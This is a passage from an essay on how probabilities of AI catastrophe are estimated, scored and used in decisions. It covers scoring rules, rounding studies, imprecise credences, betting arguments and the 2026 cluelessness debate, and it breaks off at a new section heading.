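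The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher scores are better, and the best possible is 0. Since Assad stayed, the same forecast scored ln 0.4, or −0.92. It would have scored ln 0.6, or −0.51, if he had gone. A forecaster who had been 100% sure he would go would have scored minus infinity, and her average would have stayed at minus infinity however well she forecast later.

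Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster expects her best score by reporting her actual credence. Suppose her credence is q and she reports r. Her expected Brier score is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

Her report doesn't affect q(1 − q), so she does best by reporting r = q, which makes (r − q)² zero. If her credence is 0.6, she expects a score of 0.24 when she reports 60% and a worse score of 0.33 when she reports 90%. Under the log score, she also does best by reporting r = q, where her expected score, q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r), is highest.

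Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, someone with a credence of 0.6 would expect a penalty of 0.48 for honestly reporting 0.6, but only 0.40 for reporting 1.

*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) points out that proper scoring rules can still disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters did better. This matters for rare events. For example, two people might forecast the same 100 possible accidents, one of which happens. If one person gives each accident a 0.01% chance and the other gives each 5%, the 0.01% forecasts do better on the Brier score (an average of 0.0100 against 0.0115), but the 5% forecasts do better on the log score (−0.081 against −0.092). A forecast of 1% for each accident would have done better than either on both scores.

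### What rounding loses

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good. Friedman and colleagues tell this story at the start of their study, which tested whether forecasters' exact numbers contain information that vaguer expressions lose.

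The data came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. Each year the project named the top 2% of volunteers "superforecasters".

Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bins, moved every forecast to the middle of its bin, and calculated how much this worsened the Brier scores. They used two bins to represent phrases like "we assess", which imply little more than that something is likely, three for low, moderate and high confidence, and seven for a list of phrases running from "remote" to "almost certain". Each table cell gives the mean and then the median increase in the Brier score across questions.

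| Forecasters | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% / 0.2% | 5.9% / 3.6% | 15% / 9.9% |
| Trained groups | 3.3% / 2.4% | 17.8% / 11% | 48.6% / 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% / 10.2% | 236% / 54.7% | 562% / 142% |
| Everyone | 1.9% / 1.2% | 11.8% / 7.3% | 31.4% / 22.1% |

The superforecasters' losses look so large partly because their original scores were so good. If a superforecaster gives 2% to something that doesn't happen, her Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding to two bins turns her 2% into 25% and raises her score to 0.0625, more than 150 times as high. The medians are a better guide to the usual loss, and they still show that superforecasters' exact numbers were more accurate than the rounded ones. Rounding to a newer official list of phrases, with narrower bins at the two ends, worsened superforecasters' scores much less, by 6.1%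 on average.

The study also gives a rough limit to useful precision. Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of bins into which a forecaster's estimates could be rounded without making the scores detectably worse. For the average superforecaster it was 11.3, so each bin covered about nine percentage points. That supports distinguishing 10% from 20%, but gives little support for distinguishing 10% from 11%. The test was deliberately conservative, so it may have missed some value in finer distinctions. An hour's training in probability helped people make finer distinctions, while education and numeracy made little difference.

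Many estimates of AI extinction, including both medians from the 2022 tournament, fall in the lowest of the seven equal bins, which runs from 0 to 14%. When the researchers moved every forecast in that bin to about 7%, the superforecasters' median Brier score got 32% worse. For forecasters as a whole, the mean Brier score got 3.4% worse, but the median improved slightly, and both the mean and median log scores improved. Many of them had probably been too sure that unlikely things wouldn't happen, and rounding protected them from the heaviest penalties. Jeffrey Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, but at the low end of the scale that seems to be true mainly of superforecasters.

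### From elections to extinction

Lewis, who recommends exact numbers with a statement of their resilience, thinks this kind of evidence carries over to harder subjects. He argues that if people's precise guesses beat chance on difficult geopolitical questions, similar thinking should give better-than-nothing guesses about which actions do more good.

DiGiovanni replies that an imprecise forecast isn't a randomly chosen precise one, so beating chance doesn't show that precise forecasts beat imprecise ones. He is willing to accept that superforecasters would lose information by giving very wide ranges for political events. But he knows of no evidence that they benefit from unlimited decimal places, and for rare events in the far future, errors in the third decimal place could outweigh whatever the forecaster knows. The average of 11.3 bins fits this reply well.

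DiGiovanni also asks how much we can learn from a forecaster's record in one subject about their skill in another. Nobody has direct evidence that superforecasters are well calibrated about the far future, and their political forecasts didn't depend on the behaviour of AI systems that didn't yet exist. He thinks our beliefs about how far their skill transfers should arguably be very imprecise too.

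Friedman and colleagues give Lewis some support, because they found that precision helped across many regions, topics and lengths of forecast. However, volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, while a forecast for 2100 covers about 27,000 days. The researchers say their data can't describe forecasts several years ahead.

The study also compared one number with another. A 2% forecast rounded to 25% was still a single probability, and the person who made it had believed 2%. The results show that people who have a number should not make it less precise. They don't apply to someone whose evidence never favoured one number, because that person would have had nothing to round.

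### Nobody left to keep score

Scoring works badly for a single event, even if people survive to do it. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe that would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and another gives 0.01%. If it doesn't happen, their log scores are −0.105 and −0.0001. The second person scores better, but this is very weak evidence for their estimate, because the first person also gave a 90% chance that the catastrophe wouldn't happen. Only the catastrophe itself could clearly favour one estimate, since the first person gave it a thousand times the probability that the second did.

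If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts after it happens. Scoring rules that are normally proper, meaning that forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe, then stop being proper. A forecaster who reports a risk of r can be paid only if humanity survives, when her log score is ln(1 − r), which is highest when r is zero. If she cares only about the payment, she should report no risk, whatever she believes.

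A forecaster's record on other questions could be a substitute, but only if the skill carries over to this one. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who predicts, without giving any evidence, that aliens will land within a year. We would not start preparing for a landing. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is just as unlike the events on which forecasters have earned their reputations.

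### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Even a very long record could fail to reveal a serious fault in a forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every probability exactly and report it, except that G reports anything below 1% as 1%, so a one-in-a-million risk becomes one in a hundred. They say it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of the better score.

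Their derivation is short. Call G's floor ε, which here is 0.01.

- F and G differ only on events with a probability below ε, which are 1% of the total.
- On those events, F's expected advantage is of the order of ε under the log score and ε² under the Brier score.
- Averaged over all events, the advantage shrinks to the order of ε² and ε³, or one in ten thousand and one in a million.
- The variance of each score is about 0.1, so luck moves an average of N scores by about √(0.1/N).
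- For F's advantage to stand out from the luck, N must be of the order of 1/ε⁴, or 10⁸, under the log score and 1/ε⁶, or 10¹², under the Brier score.

This leaves out constant factors. Including them gives about two billion forecasts under the log score and two trillion under the Brier score, so the argument doesn't rely on an exaggerated estimate. The argument does assume that F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, as rivals in a tournament do, luck would affect both alike, and only the questions on which they disagreed would separate their scores.

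| Comparison | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, with constants | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions | Roughly 100,000 | Roughly 100,000 |
| Same questions, all on events below 1% | Roughly 1,000 | Roughly 1,000 |

A tournament of a thousand questions would be large but possible, and larger overestimates would take fewer questions to detect. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance was one in a million, almost certainly none would happen. If the 1% estimates were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5%. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling such overestimation "empirically undetectable". A test designed for the purpose could detect it, although ordinary track records can't, because they contain few rare events.

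But such a test would need about 30,000 questions to distinguish a forecaster who says 1 in 10,000 from one who says 1 in a million. The questions would also have to be about events like dam failures or new epidemics, and a forecaster could be well calibrated about dams but not about AI.

### The top of the range

Underestimating the probability of a rare event can ruin a forecaster's record under the log score, whereas overestimating it lowers the score very little. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster with a range of estimates should report something near the top, so scoring would inflate published estimates of AI risk. They qualify this in a footnote, saying that proper scoring rules give her an incentive to report the mean.

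The footnote is right, as an example shows. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to three views, on which the risk is 0.1%, 1% and 20%. Their mean, m, is about 7%. Her expected log score for a report of r is

m ln r + (1 − m) ln(1 − r).

The three views affect her expected score only through their mean, so the best report is r = m.

| What she reports | Expected log score |
|---|---|
| 0.1%, the lowest view | −0.487 |
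| 1%, the median | −0.333 |
| 7%, the mean | −0.255 |
| 20%, the highest view | −0.321 |

The penalties are lopsided, as Narayanan and Kapoor say. Reporting the highest view hurts her score much less than reporting the lowest. But the formula already allows for this, and reporting more than 7% makes her expected score worse. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median, which is only 1% here, might better match her "true belief". If so, a report of 7% would look inflated, but 7% is also the figure she should bet at.

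Their claim holds better for someone with an imprecise credence. If her credence runs from 1% to 20% and she has no weights to put on the numbers in between, she has no mean to report. She might decide to play safe by choosing the report whose worst expected score, across all the probabilities in her range, is least bad. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, prove that if her whole range is below 50%, she will then report the top of it under the Brier score. For any probability p in her range, her expected score is

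r² + p(1 − 2r).

When r is below 0.5, this is worst when p is at its highest value, 20%. Reporting 20% gives the best protection against that case.

Scoring could therefore inflate estimates if forecasters have imprecise credences and are cautious about their scores. It is a weaker explanation for the published estimates of AI extinction, since nobody expected to score those against the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves doubt that forecasters respond to the scoring rule when the question won't resolve for decades.

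### Predicting the other forecasters

Participants in the 2022 tournament could earn bonuses for predicting each other's forecasts. This method, called reciprocal scoring, avoids the long wait for outcomes. Researchers have tested it on subjects such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, where it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

The method assumes that forecasters get closer to the truth by trying harder, and that they can best predict what others will say by working out the answer themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor take these assumptions from the paper that proposed the method. Both are plausible for an epidemic, where careful people who study the same infection data should end up with similar figures.

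They are less plausible for AI extinction. In the institute's eight-week project, the sceptics and the worried group could explain each other's arguments well but did not come to agree. A sceptic who believes the risk is 0.1% may know that most of the people whose answers she has to predict will say about 3%. She will then be paid for saying 3% because she predicted her colleagues correctly, whether or not either figure is accurate.

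Reciprocal scoring at least gives people a reason to take the exercise seriously. But if a group shares a bias, its members will score well by repeating it, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the method doesn't solve the problem of rare events or the lack of similar past cases.

### Thirty-eight answers

Another approach is to score the same people on questions that resolve sooner. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, covering AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results.

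Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the third percentile of participants.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple methods, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change method, but they did not beat the trend method.

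AI was the main exception to slow change. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three language-model tests and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
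| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Sharp numbers let us measure how badly each group was surprised. If we multiply the probabilities in each column, the four results together were about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence if the results were independent, but they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they count as closer to one surprise than to four.

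The experts' success with AI also doesn't show that they understand technology better than the superforecasters. They expected more progress in climate technology too, and there their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. A general tendency to expect fast change could explain both the experts' success with AI and their failure with climate technology.

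The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A good record on the short-term questions therefore gives no reason to prefer the AI experts' 3% for extinction to the superforecasters' 0.38%, or the reverse. The test could have missed a real connection, because there were only 38 questions, few of them were about AI, and the groups were so close in accuracy.

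Another question, which resolves in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts' view will gain a good deal of support, because they thought it nine times as likely. If he doesn't, the superforecasters' view will hardly gain any, because both groups gave that outcome more than a 90% chance. Either way, the question is about what AI can do, and the worried and sceptical groups in the eight-week project already largely agreed that powerful AI was coming.

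### Scoring a range

A range is harder to check than a single number, even when the outcome is known. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) describes a simple test, which is to add up the lower ends and the upper ends of all the ranges separately and see whether the number of events that happened lies between the two totals. Someone who gave 1–20% to each of 100 events would pass if between 1 and 20 of them happened.

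A forecaster who always says "0 to 100%" passes this test every time, so the test can't be the only standard. It also needs many events. If AI catastrophe were the only event, a range of "1% to 20%" would fail whatever happened, because the observed frequency would be either 0% or 100%, and both are outside the range.

A forecaster with an imprecise credence needs a score that she expects to be best when she reports her range honestly. The Brier score rewards honesty in this way for single probabilities. In 2012, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no score can do the same for ranges if it gives each forecast a single number and doesn't jump when the forecast changes slightly. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove a similar result in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, and their definition of honest incentives makes it easy to see why such scores fail.

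Suppose Ann has an imprecise credence of 1–20% and Beth has a sharp credence of 10%. A score gives Ann a reason to be honest only if "1–20%" is at least as good a report as "10%" under every probability in her range, including 10%, but Beth has a reason to be honest only if "10%" is strictly better when the probability is 10%. These requirements contradict each other, so no score can give both of them a reason to be honest.

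Joyce defends imprecise credences and has also argued that accuracy, or closeness to the truth, is what makes a credence rational. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use the 2012 theorem to argue that he can't keep both views, because no suitable measure of accuracy would lead a believer with an imprecise credence to keep it. Someone who thinks evidence matters in its own right can avoid the conflict by giving up the claim about accuracy. Singh and colleagues report another reply, from the philosopher Jason Konek, that the impossibility reflects what imprecision is. If Ann's evidence doesn't determine which number she should prefer, we shouldn't expect it always to determine which report she should prefer.

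In recent work, Schervish and colleagues try to get honest ranges by changing the task. They keep an ordinary proper score for single numbers but ask which reports the forecaster can't rule out. If Ann rules out a report only when another has a better expected score under every probability in her range, she will rule out 25%, because 20% does better under all of them. She can't rule out 5%, because no other report does better if the probability is 5%. That leaves exactly the reports from 1% to 20%, which is her range. But the method relies on her to list those reports honestly, since the score grades only one number at a time.

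Singh and colleagues instead bring in the person who will use the forecast. Suppose an official will act on a single number from Ann's range and pay her according to how well the decision turns out. If he has told her that he always uses the midpoint, "1–20%", "5–16%" and "10.5%" will all earn her the same, so she has no reason to report the true endpoints. But he could wait for her report and then choose at random how much weight to give each end. He would sometimes act on a number close to her 1% and sometimes on one close to her 20%, so a false endpoint could cost her money. Singh and colleagues prove that such a random method can make an honest range the best report. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the score no longer depends only on the forecast and the outcome.

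This works only if Ann accepts the official's way of settling her indecision. When he acts on the bottom of her range, she has to judge her prospects as if her credence were 1%, and when he acts on the top, as if it were 20%. His choices must also be sensitive to small differences in her range. If he had only three policies to choose from, he might pick the same one for "1–20%" as for "1–19%" and pay her the same for both. He also couldn't pay her until he knew how his decision turned out, so the method is no more useful than the Brier score for a forecast of extinction.

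## Whether sharp numbers lead to better decisions

Officials who ask for the probability of AI catastrophe mostly want it because they have to decide something. Suppose a government is considering a safety measure that costs 0.1% of what a catastrophe would destroy and halves the risk. To keep the arithmetic simple, call the loss from a catastrophe 1,000 units, so the measure costs 1 unit. If the probability of catastrophe is p, halving it saves 500p units on average, and the expected net benefit is

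500p − 1.

The measure therefore pays whenever p is above 0.2%.

Suppose an official puts the risk of extinction from AI between 0.38% and 3%, the two medians from the 2022 tournament. The measure's net benefit is 0.9 at the low end and 14 at the high end, so she should adopt it and doesn't need to narrow the range. If her range is 0.01% to 20%, the result could be anything from a loss of 0.95 to a gain of 99, and she needs a rule for deciding whether to adopt the measure.

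Someone with a range of probabilities could weight them and act on the weighted average. Or she could follow maximality, preferring one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in her range. A third possibility is a worst-case rule, under which she picks the option whose lowest expected value across her range is highest.

| Rule | Belief of 0.38–3% | Belief of 0.01–20% |
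|---|---|---|
| Mean, with equal weight on the two ends | Adopt (net benefit 7.5) | Adopt (net benefit 49) |
| Maximality | Adopt | Either choice is allowed |
| Worst case | Adopt (expected loss of 16, against 30 without the measure) | Adopt (expected loss of 101, against 200) |

Calculating the mean requires weights, which someone with an imprecise credence doesn't have. In this example, very rough weights would be enough. Even if she gave 0.01% ninety-nine times as much weight as 20%, the mean would be about 0.21%, just enough to justify the measure. She only has to judge whether 20% deserves at least a hundredth of the weight, which is much easier than choosing a single number.

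The worst-case rule gives a firm answer for both beliefs, but it uses only the top of the range. With a top of 20%, the rule would approve the measure at any cost up to 100 units, a tenth of everything at stake. The answer also depends on how she measures outcomes. If she measures gains and losses relative to doing nothing, doing nothing always scores zero and the measure's worst result is a loss of 0.95, so the rule rejects the measure.

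### Two bets that guarantee a gain

Elga thinks no rule for acting on an imprecise credence is acceptable. He imagines someone who is offered two bets in quick succession on the same claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

The bettor knows in advance that she will be offered both bets, cares only about money, and will learn nothing about the weather in between. In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, Mahtani (2016) explains that a bettor with a sharp credence would take bet A if her credence in rain were below 60%, and bet B if it were above 40%. Every number meets at least one of these conditions, so she would never refuse both.

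But suppose her credence runs from 10% to 80%. Bet A is worth $12.50 to her at 10% and −$5 at 80%, while bet B is worth −$7.50 at 10% and $10 at 80%. Maximality lets her refuse each bet. If she refuses both, she gets nothing, when taking both would have guaranteed her $5. A government could make the same mistake by rejecting two research programmes, one useful only if present methods for controlling AI keep working and the other useful only if they fail.

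Elga considers and rejects several ways to stop her from refusing both bets. She could bet as though her credence were 45%, the midpoint of her range. Then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would be worth exactly $45 to her, and anyone suspicious of a credence of exactly 45% should also be suspicious of that price. Alternatively, refusing bet A could narrow her credence to 60–80%, so that she would want bet B. Elga objects that, by the same logic, putting on a rain poncho would make her more confident of rain.

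She could also plan to accept bet B if she refuses bet A. Elga objects that when she gets to bet B, its payoffs are the same as if nobody had offered her bet A, and payoffs are all she cares about. He thinks a rule against breaking plans, with no further justification, is as arbitrary as a rule against breaking mirrors.

Several philosophers replied that a person who looks ahead can avoid the trap. If she follows the worst-case rule, she can predict what she will do about bet B. If she has taken bet A, adding bet B guarantees her $5, while refusing it leaves her with a worst-case expected loss of $5, so she will take it. If she has refused bet A, bet B alone has a worst-case expected loss of $7.50, so she will refuse it. Her first decision is therefore between a certain $5 and nothing, so she takes both bets.

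In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that his argument does not work against the worst-case rule, but added that the rule can require people to pay to avoid relevant information. In White's painted coin example, suppose a woman can bet on heads, winning $15 or losing $10. Before she looks at the coin, her credence in heads is 0.5 and the bet is worth $2.50. After she looks, her credence will run from 0.1 to 0.9 whichever side is up, so she will refuse the bet under the worst-case rule. Under that rule, she should therefore pay up to $2.50 to avoid looking.

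The look-ahead reply doesn't work under maximality, because that rule permits either choice about bet B, so someone who follows it can't predict which she will make. Mahtani argues that people with imprecise credences bet in unstable ways, and that this undermines every reply that relies on predicting the next choice. She thinks a defence may still exist but won't be easy to make.

Others argue that the trap is less serious. Maximality permits her to refuse each bet but doesn't require it, so she can take both. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about rationality and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable series of decisions. Isaac Levi, whom Elga cites, went further and accepted that refusing both bets can be rational. Teddy Seidenfeld was also sure that someone who would bet neither on an event nor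 against it at odds of 1:2 may be rational.

Levi's position is hard to accept when the $5 is certain. But the bettor can avoid losing it by applying maximality to whole plans before the first offer. Refusing both bets is worse than taking both under every distribution in her set, so maximality rules out refusing both, and she only has to remember this when bet B arrives. Elga's complaint about plans is a problem for someone who considers each bet afresh, but a government can easily avoid it by considering both research programmes in the same budget. Elga's argument is a good reason not to take related decisions one at a time, but a weaker reason to think that every credence must be sharp.

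### Waiting for more evidence

The resilience of a person's sharp credence, meaning how firm it is, matters if she can delay her decision or revise it later, but not otherwise. Suppose two officials both put the risk at 1%, so the safety measure has an expected net benefit of 4 for each of them. The first is sure that a year of research would leave her estimate at 1%. The second expects the research to move hers to either 0.01% or 20%. For her present credence to be 1%, she must think the fall about 95% likely and the rise about 5% likely.

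The first official gains nothing by waiting, but the second would learn whether the measure is worth buying. About 95% of the time she would save its cost, and about 5% of the time she would buy it for a net benefit of 99. Her expected benefit from waiting is 4.9, compared with 4 from acting now. She should be willing to pay up to 0.9 units for the research, almost as much as the measure costs.

But while she waits, a catastrophe could happen that the measure might have prevented. If waiting a year would lose more than about 18% of the measure's benefit, she should act now.

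She may be able to act and learn at once. Suppose the measure costs 0.1 units a year for ten years and the government can repeal it at any time. She could adopt it now, do the research, and repeal it if the risk turns out to be 0.01%. Her expected benefit would be about 4.8, nearly as good as waiting, without leaving anyone unprotected for a year. She couldn't do this with a measure that is hard to reverse, such as dismantling an industry.

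AI development itself may be hard to reverse, which is a reason to delay it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology later if its costs are irreversible. Someone with a low estimate of the risk that new evidence could easily change might therefore favour a slower release of AI systems than someone whose identical estimate rests on much better evidence.

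The value of information also affects what people should study. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* discusses the claim that economic growth in poorer countries is good for the long-term future. Its author expects more thought to change his estimate and considers the answer very important, so he thinks it would be a grave mistake to make a naive guess and work on easier, less consequential questions instead. Readers can apply the same reasoning to an estimate of AI risk if its author also states how much they expect more thought to change it.

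### A measure that might backfire

So far we have assumed that the safety measure certainly reduces the risk, and that the only doubt is whether it reduces it enough. But many real measures might increase the risk, and DiGiovanni collects examples from other writers. Research that advances alignment more than AI capabilities could still be harmful if alignment depends on a long series of steps that nobody can speed up. Public tests of what AI can do might help companies train stronger models more than they help governments make policy.

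Suppose the official has settled on a risk of exactly 3%, but the measure might either halve it or raise it by half. As in the example of an AI pause, her credence that it would help runs from 0.4 to 0.7. If q is the probability that it helps, the expected net benefit is

15q − 15(1 − q) − 1 = 30q − 16.

The net benefit is −4 when q is 0.4 and 5 when q is 0.7. The three rules now differ. At the midpoint, 0.55, the net benefit is 0.5, so the official should adopt the measure. Under the worst-case rule, she should do nothing, because the measure could raise her expected loss from 30 to 34. Maximality permits either choice.

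Her sharp p(doom) didn't help her decide. If she had put the risk at 20% instead of 3%, the net benefit would have ranged from −21 to 39, making the decision more important but no easier. Two people arguing about whether to pause AI could agree on the exact probability of catastrophe and still not know whether a pause would lower it.

Research may be less useful here too. Learning whether computing power would build up during a pause might leave the official undecided, just as the extra signatures on the open letter might, because she still couldn't tell whether reckless developers would obey the pause. DiGiovanni concludes that studying the tractable parts of a problem can be futile when the direction of the effect still depends on the other parts.

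### Does maximality permit anything?

If maximality often gives no answer, a person who follows it may be free to do almost anything. Andreas Mogensen made this point in 2020 by comparing two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation hands out bednets that save lives, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to seriously ill children. Bednets may increase population growth, which could strain natural resources, reduce the number of wild animals, and speed up innovation and economic growth. Each of these effects could change the long-term future, including the risk of extinction. Some plausible ways of weighing them favour Make-A-Wish, so maximality permits a donor who cares about everyone, whenever they live, to give to Make-A-Wish.

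The abstract of Mogensen's paper, in the forum post *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, concludes that no compelling decision theory both takes such deep uncertainty seriously and supports the usual priorities of effective altruists who care about the long term. Some critics take the result to show that imprecise credences are a mistake. Halstead, commenting under the post, wrote that even someone with very wide ranges will surely have different mean estimates for different problems. But this assumes that the person has the weights needed to calculate a mean.

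DiGiovanni replies that maximality doesn't permit foolish behaviour in everyday life, because no plausible distribution makes wandering blindly into the road safer than using the pavement. He says it gives so little guidance about charities because the donor wants to improve the whole future of the universe. He thinks the trouble may lie in the scale of that ambition, and that changing our beliefs just to get more comfortable advice would be motivated reasoning.

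He also argues that when maximality permits several options, a person can choose between them for other reasons rather than at random. She might think she has a duty to end an atrocity that is happening now, such as factory farming, or that she shouldn't break a promise for the sake of speculative benefits. Her choice then reflects her values and needn't reveal a hidden best guess about the consequences.

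The first answer doesn't cover the official with a belief of 0.01–20%. Even if she cares only about people alive today, maximality permits her to reject a measure that gives up 1 unit for a chance to save 100. This is because her range extends below 0.2%, not because of the strange scale of the universe. The second answer does cover her, since she could adopt the measure on the grounds that a government owes its citizens protection from serious dangers. But a colleague could appeal to the freedom of the companies it restricts, and maximality wouldn't settle which reason is stronger.

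### Acting on a best guess

This dispute became more active in 2026. In June, DiGiovanni summarised a longer argument in *Cluelessness* (2026) and asked for critiques. He argues that many possible effects of our actions have never occurred to us, so people who try to improve the whole future impartially can't justify preferring one action to another. In August, the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, held *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026).

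Some contributors argued that people should act as if their probabilities were precise, even if they never write them down. They pointed out that everyday choices can also have effects that nobody has thought of or can firmly limit, yet we act on our best guesses anyway. DiGiovanni's road example suggests an answer, because every plausible way of filling the gaps there favours the pavement. Every value in the range from 0.38% to 3% likewise favours the same choice for the official who holds it, but the other official's range, from 0.01% to 20%, includes values that favour different choices.

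They also argued that a person can have good reasons for a hunch without being able to state them. Mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls every unexplained estimate arbitrary. But mathematicians have seen many of their hunches proved or refuted, and nobody has had that kind of practice predicting AI catastrophes.

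A third argument was that unknown effects cancel out. If someone puts two hidden piles of weights on a scale, you don't expect them to balance exactly, but you have no reason to expect the scale to tip left rather than right. This reasoning works for the piles because, as with Alexander's two bins, the labels are arbitrary, but pausing AI and not pausing it aren't interchangeable in that way.

Vasco Grilo, who shared Elga's paper on the forum in July, agreed with its claim that credences should be sharp, so DiGiovanni's argument did not concern him. DiGiovanni also quotes Nate Soares, who wrote that every decision is a kind of bet, so "when it comes time to act, we still have to cash out our uncertainty."

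The blogger theviolethour argues in *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* that estimating a probability may not be the best first step. A poker player who knows the rules and the deck will probably do better by calculating the odds, but someone who doesn't know what a card game is should start by asking what everyone is doing. Explicit probabilities help once a person understands the situation well enough, and theviolethour doubts that forecasts of advanced AI have reached that point. But this advice only helps people who have time to ask. If a government must vote on a safety measure tonight, abstaining has the same effect as rejecting it.

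### Stricter rules for imprecise beliefs

Two of the prize-winning essays from August keep imprecise credences but aim to get more advice from them. *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions* looks for options that are never the best choice. Suppose the government could also buy a weaker measure that costs 0.9 units and removes a quarter of the risk, for a net benefit of 250p − 0.9. This measure is never the best choice, because doing nothing is better when the risk is below 0.2% and the full measure is better when it is above 0.2%. Maximality still permits the weaker measure for a belief of 0.01–20%, because it beats doing nothing at 20% and beats the full measure at 0.01%.

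But tossing a coin between the full measure and doing nothing has an expected net benefit of 250p − 0.5, which is 0.4 units better than the weaker measure at every level of risk. The essay uses this kind of comparison to rule out options like the weaker measure, and recommends choosing an option that is uniquely best under at least one distribution. The official must still choose between the full measure and nothing. One of the judges objected that being best under one distribution is very weak support for an option. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one distribution and terrible under another.

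In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Magnus Vinding argues that preferences should come in degrees. Under maximality, a tiny change in a belief can eliminate a firm recommendation. If the official's range of 0.38–3% extended down to 0.19%, the measure would go from required to optional, even though adopting it could lose at most 0.05 units and might still gain 14.

Vinding suggests dividing the difference between the midpoints of two options' expected-value ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For the safety measure, this gives 0.38 under the narrow belief and 0.33 under the wide one. The two results are close, even though the measure is always the better option under the narrow belief and may not be under the wide one, because the method ignores that a high risk makes both options worse together. One judge preferred to start from the differences between the options,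 which avoids this problem. Dividing the midpoint of the net benefit's range by half its width gives 1.14 under the narrow belief and 0.98 under the wide one. A result above 1 means that the measure is better across the whole range, so under the wide belief it is better across nearly all of it.

A graded rule like this matches the common-sense view that the official should probably buy the measure. But its midpoints depend on the exact endpoints of her range, and the rule is open to Elga's objection that a vague belief shouldn't produce an exact price. A commenter under Vinding's essay doubted that a representor contains meaningful information beyond what all its members agree on.

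Another winning essay defended bracketing, which means deciding based only on the consequences we aren't clueless about. In one version, an action is preferable if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, ignoring people for whom we can't tell. The judges liked its rigour but doubted that it would give much practical guidance, since bednets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

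According to *Results cluelessness critiques competition*, the 76 entries did not significantly change the judges' minds. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who had worked with DiGiovanni on the same ideas. Their verdict shows that people who held the position were satisfied with their own answers to the critics, which is weaker evidence than a neutral panel could have provided.

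### From yes or no to how much

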